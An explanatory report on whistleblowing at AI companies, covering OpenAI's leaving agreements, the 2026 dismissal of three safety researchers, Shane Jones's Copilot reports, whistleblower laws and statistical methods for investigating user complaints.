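OpenAI published its policy after a dispute about what former employees could say. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the agreements behind the dispute to 2017. People leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made this promise. If they refused, they risked losing *vested equity*, the share of the company they had already earned. This secrecy helps explain why the public did not learn of the terms for years.

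Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign. On 11 May 2024 he confirmed this on the online forum LessWrong and said the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published an investigation into the agreements on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

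OpenAI went on to tell current and former staff that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard leaving agreements and to release former employees from it, unless the ban was mutual. In less than a month it had withdrawn, at least on paper, the terms that had caused the outcry. Further demands followed anyway:

- The *Right to Warn* letter came out on 4 June 2024. Its demand for a safe way to report risks concerned an *unfixed hazard*, because removing the ban on criticism did not create one.
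- In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. This is also best classed as an *unfixed hazard*. OpenAI's promises in May were about criticism and equity, while the complaint was about access to regulators. AIWI found no public record of any action by the SEC.
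- Later in July, five US senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns. They were asking for proof that the fix had worked. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, but only five have publicly said that OpenAI released them. It may have released everyone, so this was a possible *unfixed hazard*.
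- In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would make such agreements unenforceable against people who report AI dangers. No law stopped OpenAI or a rival from writing similar terms again, so this too was an *unfixed hazard*. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

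OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and said it had long had such a policy. AIWI also gives April 2024 as the publication date, but OpenAI's statement mentions April only as the month the Integrity Line launched.

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, supported by Kokotajlo among others, for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had already published its policy. AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers are. For OpenAI, this is the closest thing in the sequence to *escalation*, because campaigners wanted more than the policy it had published. But a published policy doesn't show that a reporting channel works, so campaigners had a reason to ask for figures even if they didn't see OpenAI's concession as a sign that it was receptive.

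Anthropic's severance agreements had similar terms. When people began discussing them in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish a reporting policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. But AIWI had itself spent five months campaigning for publication, and California's law was about to take effect.

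### When many reports are a good sign

The number of internal reports depends both on how many problems there are and on how willing staff are to report them, so a doubling of reports does not necessarily mean that the company is in trouble. Suppose one company has 100 problems and staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 and staff report half. The second company receives 20 reports and the first only 10, although the first has more than twice as many problems.

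Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) draws on more than a million reports that staff of American listed companies made through systems run by NAVEX, which supplies Anthropic's channel. Companies with more reports than expected for a business of their kind tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. In a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the step from an average company to a fairly heavy user, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

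This is evidence that a heavily used reporting channel is usually working, but it doesn't prove that reports prevent harm, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. All the companies used the same provider, and their staff reported many kinds of workplace problem, so the study provides little evidence about dangerous AI models in particular. The finding is still a reason not to reward managers for keeping the number of reports down. If reports about one product suddenly rise, however, the company should investigate that product.

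*Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (2019), by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips, examined 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers generally raised a concern internally at least twice before going outside, if they went outside at all. With each attempt they tended to turn to someone more independent, such as a senior manager after a line manager. A company therefore often has more than one chance to deal with a concern before a regulator or journalist hears about it.

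The sample probably makes internal channels look worse than they are, since people whose managers fix the problem immediately have little reason to call an advice line. It also leaves out anyone who goes to a journalist without seeking advice first. So the study describes the steps taken by people who ran into difficulty, and cannot show what share of all concerned employees eventually take their concerns outside the organization.

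American figures support this. AIWI reports that in 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the SEC in 2021, the person had first reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had reported internally. The 95% is a share of retaliation cases, not of all people who report internally. If most whistleblowers report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. Employers also find it harder to punish someone who went straight to a regulator, because they may not know who it was.

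### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, and found that it would produce violent and sexualised pictures. CNBC reported in March 2024 that he had begun reporting this internally in December 2023. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but kept the product available and referred him to OpenAI, whose model generated the images.

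Jones said he heard nothing from OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, and took it down when Microsoft's legal department told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to US senators. On 6 March he wrote to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and to Microsoft's board. Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and encouraged staff to use them. Within days it had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, though CNBC could still produce other violent images.

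Jones kept complaining because the hazard remained, so his later demands fall under *unfixed hazard*. He first wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he asked it to add a warning and change the age rating of its Android app. He took these smaller requests to more powerful people, so a manager who saw only the growing list of recipients might have mistakenly thought that he was escalating.

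Referring Jones to OpenAI may have made technical sense, but it left him to pursue another company about a product his own employer was selling. Microsoft could have passed the report to OpenAI itself, stayed responsible for the answer and told Jones when to expect it. AIWI records that Microsoft never took the product off the market but has updated some of its safety features. Jones still works there. The timing suggests that his letters and the press coverage prompted the changes in March, though Microsoft may already have been preparing them.

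### Why 22 cases cannot give a success rate

Jones's case is one of 22 in AIWI's *Case Studies*, a collection last updated in March 2026. Six of the whistleblowers are named, including Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook. The other 16 cases come from anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI found more than 70 cases and chose those about AI safety or the leading AI companies. It invited the whistleblowers to comment on its accounts but did not contact the companies.

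AIWI reports that all six named cases led to some change or other effect at the company. These cases may overstate how often speaking up works, because AIWI could only find cases that had become public, and a case is more likely to become well known if something came of it. If 100 employees reported hazards, companies acted on six of the reports, and only those six reached the newspapers, a researcher who collected cases from newspapers would find a success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 6%.

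AIWI also counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect on the company. Almost any whistleblower famous enough to be in the collection will have caused some scrutiny, whether or not the hazard remains. The cases also don't show what would have happened without the whistleblowers. For example, Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla came before a recall of two million vehicles, but regulators had other evidence too.

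To measure a channel's success, a researcher would need every report made through it over some period, including those that led nowhere. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as success, such as a hazard that an independent test no longer finds. Companies hold most of this information. Until they publish it, the collection is better used to see which routes people take and what they lose by reporting. For example, according to AIWI's summary, the six named people tried internal channels first, but its case list shows this for only four. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remained unemployed.

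### Signs that a channel is failing

Some signs are visible from outside, while others appear only in a company's own records:

- *Staff take a concern outside after reporting it inside.* One person may simply refuse to accept a fair answer. When several unconnected people do it, the channel is the likelier cause.
- *Reports dry up while incidents continue.* Staff may have decided that reporting is useless or dangerous. An anonymous survey can test this by asking whether they would use the channel and whether they know it exists.
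- *Different people keep reporting the same hazard.* The company may be closing each report without fixing the cause.
- *The company closes safety reports without testing anything.* Its records show who made the decision, but not whether the safeguard works.
- *Reporters have to chase for news.* This matters most when a launch is close, because a late answer may have the same effect as a refusal.
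- *The company finds leakers faster than it examines what they leaked.* AIWI cites reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that searched staff messages and emails to identify who had seen leaked information. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, but employees who know about such a tool may doubt any promise of anonymity.
- *Board members learn of a serious concern from a journalist.* Somebody inside probably knew, and either did not report it or could not get it to the board.

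A board can check for several of these at once by asking for the ten oldest open safety reports, with the person responsible for each and the date the reporter last heard anything.

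## Disciplining staff who have complained

Suppose the engineer who found the failing safeguard sends her test results to an outside expert, and the company dismisses her for sharing confidential information. She may have broken a sensible rule, since a rival could use the results, but her manager may also have wanted her gone ever since she complained. If the company would only have warned a colleague who shared the same results but had never complained, it dismissed her because of her complaint, which is retaliation even if she broke the rule.

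Outsiders can seldom find such a colleague, so they have to rely on six tests:

- *Was the rule clear beforehand?* A vague rule lets managers choose whom to punish.
- *Did the company treat others who broke it alike?* This comes closest to the real question, but the evidence is usually in confidential personnel files.
- *When did the company act?* A dismissal soon after a complaint is suspicious, unless the company discovered a breach at the same time.
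- *Did its reasons stay the same?* Adding detail is normal. Dropping one reason for another suggests that the first was an excuse.
- *Who decided?* Someone whom the complaint criticised has a motive to punish.
- *Did an independent person review the decision?* A reviewer needs to see the evidence and be able to reverse the result.

### OpenAI's search for a leak

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had all worked on keeping AI systems under human control. In 2025, before they joined the company, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. They argued that developers should preserve this reasoning because it helps people catch a model misbehaving.

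By August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose workings humans cannot see. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. He also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that inquiry.

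On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

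OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time". They argued that if people could now be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed.

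### How the dismissals fare on the six tests

OpenAI has not said publicly which policy each researcher broke, so outsiders can't judge how clear the policies were. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal. Korbak said he had used both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack to talk to Greenblatt, and called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. He now wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. When it agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it said its own employees should share information with them, except in listed categories such as model architectures. OpenAI might have worried about Balesni's conversations for a similar reason, since his proposal and the leak were both about model architecture.

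The more innocent employees use disappearing messages, the less those messages prove. Suppose investigators think a particular employee has a 10% chance of being the leaker, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If half of innocent employees also use them, finding that this employee does raises the chance to only about 17%. If just 5% of innocent employees use them, it rises to about 67%. OpenAI may have had other evidence, and the spokeswoman said that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

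No public evidence shows whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way. It questioned other people, but the Journal did not report who they were or what happened to them. Whom a company searches matters as much as whom it punishes, because if half the staff discuss work on Signal and the company checks only its critics' phones, every breach it finds will be by a critic. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking among other things whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

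The timing gives some support to OpenAI. The researchers had been raising concerns for months, and the company acted only after a leak gave it a separate reason to investigate. But the leak was about the kind of design they had opposed. They knew the subject, cared about it and had outside contacts who agreed with them, which made them natural suspects whether or not anyone held a grudge against them. An employer looking for the source of a safety leak will often start with the people who complained.

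OpenAI has accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information since its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, but the details have changed. OpenAI initially told staff that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. After they published their letter, the company said it had found a wider breach of trust than the letter described. It told NPR, in the report that KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI may have made these statements because it was protecting private evidence or because it needed a better reason for the firings.

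The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wiblin thinks the differences suggest that the reasons were probably pretexts, especially as the three meetings took place at the same time. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because three people can break three different rules, and an employer may hold simultaneous meetings simply to stop staff warning one another.

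Wang's case is harder for OpenAI to explain. She says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and says she asked OpenAI to remove it almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported this immediately and, by her account, showed it to nobody. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the email, that statement contradicts the only reason she says it gave her.

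Korbak says he learned of his dismissal at a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, but neither side has said who made the decision or whether anyone who had argued with the researchers took part. OpenAI describes its investigation as internal and has not announced an independent review. It could arrange one without revealing secrets. A retired judge, for example, could see the evidence, hear both sides in private and publish only a finding on whether the company would have dismissed someone who had done the same things without complaining.

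The public evidence shows that OpenAI handled the dismissals badly, but it does not establish that they were retaliation. Written reasons and an outside review would have protected whichever side was in the right, the company or the researchers.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, however, that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

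### Three earlier cases

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying and said she would agree a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. The company said she had submitted the paper too late for internal review, but colleagues published figures suggesting that Google often approved papers at short notice. If so, Google enforced a deadline against her that it often waived for others. It later changed its procedures for reviewing research and handling departures.

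In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Months earlier, it had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to look into unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He linked his dismissal to his security warnings, while OpenAI said they had not led to it, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had said it fired him instead of warning him because of his memo to the board. If that is true, the dismissal was at least partly retaliation even if he also broke a rule, because the complaint made the penalty heavier.

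Lukasz Krupski, a service technician at Tesla in Norway, complained to managers about safety at his workplace. He told The New York Times that he was then harassed, threatened and eventually fired. He also gave a large collection of internal files to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which began reporting on them in May 2023. Tesla said a disgruntled former employee had abused his access to its systems. Krupski won two cases in which judges examined his claims, so his account is easier to trust than one that the two sides have only argued over in public.

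### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so whistleblowers need a law that forbids dismissing them for whistleblowing. California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026. Senator Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

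| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a serious public danger, or a security weakness that could let AI technology be stolen |
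| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The employer or a public authority; the public under certain conditions | The employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees | Compensation, interim relief and other remedies under national law | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit if it is slow; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
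| Burden of proof | The employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment; the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The employee shows a report and a later harm; the employer must then prove that it had other, justified grounds | Much the same as in California |

Under all three laws, the employer has to show whether it would have treated a colleague who never complained the same way, which helps employees because the employer holds the records. The EU directive helps them most, since the employer must justify the punishment even if the employee hasn't shown any link between it and the report. The directive also protects people who go public if the danger to the public is imminent, or if nobody takes appropriate action on an outside report within three months (six in some cases). But it works through the laws of EU member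 states, so an engineer in San Francisco is unlikely to benefit.

Under SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably did work that the law covers. Their internal warnings about models that people could no longer monitor might be protected if the three reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial, and told someone with the right authority. If a court found that those warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the three anyway.

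None of the three laws lists private evaluators, such as METR and Greenblatt, among the people to whom staff may safely disclose a danger. AI companies are inviting these evaluators in, yet an employee who tells them too much may have no whistleblower protection. A company can close this gap itself by promising, in its contract with the evaluator, not to punish staff for answering the evaluator's questions honestly.

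### How common retaliation is

In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board reported on surveys of federal employees from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, reports that 82% of the named employees who had exposed fraud at large American companies said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

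The two figures cover different groups of employees. The federal surveys include minor reports that managers dealt with quietly, while Dyck and his colleagues studied major frauds that became public. The three OpenAI researchers are more like the employees in the fraud study, and an engineer who reports a faulty test to her manager is more like those in the surveys. Both figures also rely on employees' own accounts. Some may have mistaken fair enforcement of a rule for retaliation, and others may never have learned that complaining lost them a promotion.

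Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples, totalling 18,781 people, for *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) and concluded that a whistleblower's situation probably predicts retaliation better than personal characteristics do. In an earlier study of federal employees, *Retaliation Against Whistle Blowers* (1986), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli found that whistleblowers reported more retaliation when managers did not support them, when the wrongdoing was serious and when they had gone outside the organisation.

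Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), found that retaliation was most certain and severe when the misconduct was part of how the organisation regularly made its money. They studied ordinary employers, but at an AI company, an employee who complains that it is building more powerful models too fast probably runs a greater risk than one who reports a faulty filter, because the complaint about speed threatens the company's main business.

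### Whether punishment silences staff

Punishing an employee can make that person more likely to speak publicly and their colleagues less likely to speak at all. Dismissed employees have already lost the job that gave them a reason to keep quiet. Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their concerns to OpenAI's oversight bodies and to the public within about a week, and members of Congress soon took up the case. Studies cannot easily measure whether punishment leads people to speak publicly. Near and Miceli found a link between retaliation and reporting outside the organization, but it may arise because employers punish people who report outside, because punished people then report outside, or both.

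The evidence about the effect on colleagues is weaker. The three researchers who warned of a chilling effect have an interest in saying so, and frightened people are hard to survey. What staff say they would do also doesn't reliably predict what they do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that personal characteristics and circumstances were more strongly linked to whether people intended to blow the whistle than to whether they did. A survey in which many employees say a dismissal would silence them may therefore overstate the dismissal's effect.

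Fear among staff could especially damage outside evaluations. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo therefore needs employees who will tell it where to look. Wang worries that they "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

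The dismissals did not stop all criticism. More than two dozen sources contributed to Mills's report on fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which appeared nearly eight weeks later. Nobody knows how many of them worked at OpenAI, or how many would have spoken without the dismissals. But if an employer punishes open critics, the remaining ones may talk to journalists anonymously, and the employer then cannot ask them what they have seen.

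## Investigating complaints from users and outside researchers

When staff are afraid to speak up, a company depends more on users and outside researchers to tell it about hazards. It then has to work out the cause from many short, partly mistaken reports.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine. One parent presses the "bad answer" button, another emails customer support, a third complains on social media, and a pharmacist who tests chatbots in her spare time writes to the security team. Four employees each see one wrong answer, apologise, explain that chatbots make mistakes and close the complaint. None notices that all four people entered a child's weight in pounds and the chatbot read it as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) would get more than twice the right dose.

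Each reply was reasonable for a single wrong answer. The fault becomes visible only when somebody reads the four complaints together.

### From separate complaints to a finding

The company first needs to collect reports from every route in one place, because its own monitoring software will not find everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for harmful advice, because software can detect a crashed server more easily than a confident answer with a wrong number.

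Someone then ranks the reports by how bad the outcome could be. The Netherlands does this with healthcare complaints. According to *Using Text Mining Techniques to Identify Health Care Providers With Patient Safety Problems*, a national contact point answers most of them with advice or a referral to local committees and counsellors, and sends only potential major safety risks to inspectors. The ranking should not depend on whether anyone has been hurt yet, so a complaint from a parent who spotted a wrong dose in time should be treated as urgently as one from a parent who didn't.

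Next, the company *groups* complaints that describe the same hazard, whichever team received them. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, but a company can count it both ways. If 12 people report the dose fault, the company needs one record of the fault with 12 complaints attached, so that it can see that the complaints are related and how far the fault has spread.

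The company must also reproduce the fault, which is harder with a chatbot than with most software because the same question can produce different answers. If one answer in 20 gives the wrong dose, an employee who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. She would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. She also needs the version of the model that the parent used and, if possible, the whole conversation. A business that builds its product on another company's model may not have all of this, and keeping more user data creates privacy risks. One failed attempt to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence that the complainant was wrong.

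The company estimates how many people the fault affects, then decides whether the hazard is real, how urgent it is and who must deal with it. It should write down its reasons so that anyone who handles the next complaint can check whether they still hold. The company can act before it understands the cause. If a chatbot gives wrong medicine doses for children because it confuses units, the company could block those answers on the first afternoon and look for the cause later.

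Finally, the company *tells* the complainants what it found and what it will do. This is courteous, and it also helps the company, because the pharmacist can repeat her test and report whether the fault is gone.

### What hospitals learned from complaint letters

Hospitals have missed failures in care by reading complaints one at a time. A public inquiry in 2013 examined years of neglect at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England. Patients and families had sent many complaints that showed something was seriously wrong, but the inquiry's report said the complaints system "failed to draw the necessary alarm signals" (quoted in Van Dael, Reader and colleagues, *Do national policies for complaint handling in English hospitals support quality improvement?*, 2022).

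Alex Gillespie and Tom Reader, psychologists at the London School of Economics, developed a method for finding such signals. *The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool* (2016) sorts the problems in each complaint letter into seven categories: quality, safety, environment, institutional processes, listening, communication, and respect and patient rights. A reader scores each category from 0 (not present) to 3 (high severity), records the stage of care, such as examination or discharge, and separately scores the resulting harm. Readers must rely on the letter's contents and must not judge the complainant's motives or right to complain.

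To test the method, Gillespie and Reader gave 14 people with postgraduate training in psychology five hours of instruction and asked them to score 125 letters. These readers found an average of nearly two problems per letter, so a hospital that files each letter under one heading misses about half of the problems patients reported. Agreement between the readers ranged from 0.69 for safety to 0.91 for respect and patient rights, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter measure gave only 0.48 to 0.61. This level of agreement is good enough to show trends across hundreds of letters, but not to decide an individual case on one reader's score. The readers were not doctors, which suggests that an AI company could train support staff to do the first sorting so that its engineers can work on the faults.

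Gillespie and Reader (2018) then used the method on 1,110 complaints from across England. They looked for *hot spots*, where serious harm was concentrated, and *blind spots*, which hospitals find difficult to monitor. Safety problems during examinations were one hot spot. One blind spot was systemic failure made up of many small problems in different places, which is almost impossible to see in any one complaint because each problem may deserve only an apology.

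A commenter on Gillespie and Reader's 2016 paper objected that the number and strength of complaints may not reflect the standard of care. This is a good reason not to rank hospitals by complaints. Gillespie and Reader warned that counting complaints without considering their severity penalises hospitals that invite them, and suggested that the best result might be a high share of mild complaints. The objection matters less to a company looking for hazards in its own product. Three complaints about pounds and kilograms are worth checking even if they don't show whether the chatbot is better than a rival's.

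AI companies will be tempted to have a language model sort complaints, but they would need careful human judgements to check it against. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, two trained people coded each complaint and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

### Estimating how many people a fault affects

Most people who run into a fault never report it. If one in 50 affected users complains, 12 complaints suggest about 600 affected users.

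This estimate depends heavily on the complaint rate. The same 12 complaints would suggest 120 affected users if one in 10 complains, and 2,400 if one in 200 does. Even if the rate is exactly one in 50, chance means that anything from about 300 to 1,050 affected users could plausibly produce 12 complaints. The company must also count people rather than messages, because one user can send all 12.

A company can measure its complaint rate using a fault that affected a known number of users. If an outage cut off 5,000 users and 100 of them complained, the rate was one in 50. Users notice an outage, but a parent may never learn that a dose was wrong, so the complaint rate for the dose fault is probably lower, and more families were probably affected than a rate of one in 50 would suggest. Where its privacy rules allow, the company would do better to search a sample of conversations for children's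 weights in pounds and count the wrong answers directly.

The ranking by severity still applies when a less serious fault affects more people. A fault that doubles the dose for six children is more urgent than one that shows 600 people the wrong date.

### Telling a pattern from a coincidence

A few similar complaints in one month may be the first sign of a new fault, or they may be bad luck. Suppose a category of complaint normally brings 0.5 complaints a month, or one every two months. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of getting exactly *k* of them in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

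P(*k*) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5^*k* / *k*!

This gives a 60.7% chance of no complaints, 30.3% of one and 7.6% of two, so three or more complaints arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. A manager who sees three would naturally suspect a real fault.

But a company that watches 200 such categories should expect about three false alarms a month (200 × 1.4%) and has a 94% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but makes real faults easier to miss. The last column of the table assumes that a new fault has raised one category from 0.5 complaints a month to 3.

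| Complaints needed to raise an alarm | Expected false alarms a month | Chance of detecting the fault in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 18% |

The right threshold depends on what the company does when an alarm goes off. Three false alarms a month are acceptable if each one only requires an employee to read three complaints and try to reproduce the fault, because the system catches more than half of such faults in their first month. The same number would be intolerable if each alarm led the company to withdraw the product. A company can therefore set a low threshold for a quick check and require more evidence, such as a reproduced fault, before it takes drastic action.

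The company should also set different thresholds for different hazards. One credible report of a dangerous dose should be enough to prompt a check, whereas five complaints about clumsy wording may not be. The company can also catch slower faults by counting complaints over a longer period. An alarm set at six complaints in three months produces about as many false alarms as one set at four in a month. By the end of three months, the three-month alarm would have detected the fault in the table 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the monthly one.

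These figures are based on the assumption that complaints arrive independently. One viral post can bring 50 complaints about a single wrong answer, and a product that doubles its users will probably get more complaints in every category. The company needs to update the complaint rates it considers normal as the product grows, and check whether complainants are describing their own experience.

### What AI developers say in public

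Outsiders can rarely follow a complaint through an AI company, so researchers have studied what developers say publicly after something goes wrong. The AI Incident Database collects news and other public reports of harm involving AI. In 2023, its editors began tagging reports that contained an official response, in which an organization allegedly responsible for the system directly acknowledged the incident on its own initiative. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the database's 962 incidents and read every report on the 48 that had a tagged response.

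The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses across those 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five met the definition. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers had said. In some, a company had commented only because a journalist or regulator asked, and it often blamed the user or another firm. The five included statements from Microsoft and Google about their chatbots. They expressed an intention to improve but did not explain what the companies had learned or what they would do differently.

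The study shows that developers seldom volunteer a public account of an incident, even one that reached the news. It does not show that they ignored 97% of complaints, because the 97% is a share of tagged reports, many of which did not come from a developer. The database also relies on English-language media and would miss a thorough investigation if the company replied to the complainant in private.

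In a July 2026 paper, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed laws, definitions and proposals for reporting AI incidents and compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. About half of the frameworks described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The researchers found no standard way to rank incidents across the industry and no widely used system for recording near misses, such as a parent catching a wrong dose. They read only public documents, so a developer may investigate more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

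Companies listed on American stock exchanges must by law tell investors about important risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these warnings match the harm that AI systems do. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after the incident.

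In half of these cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk, either before or after the incident. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. But the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

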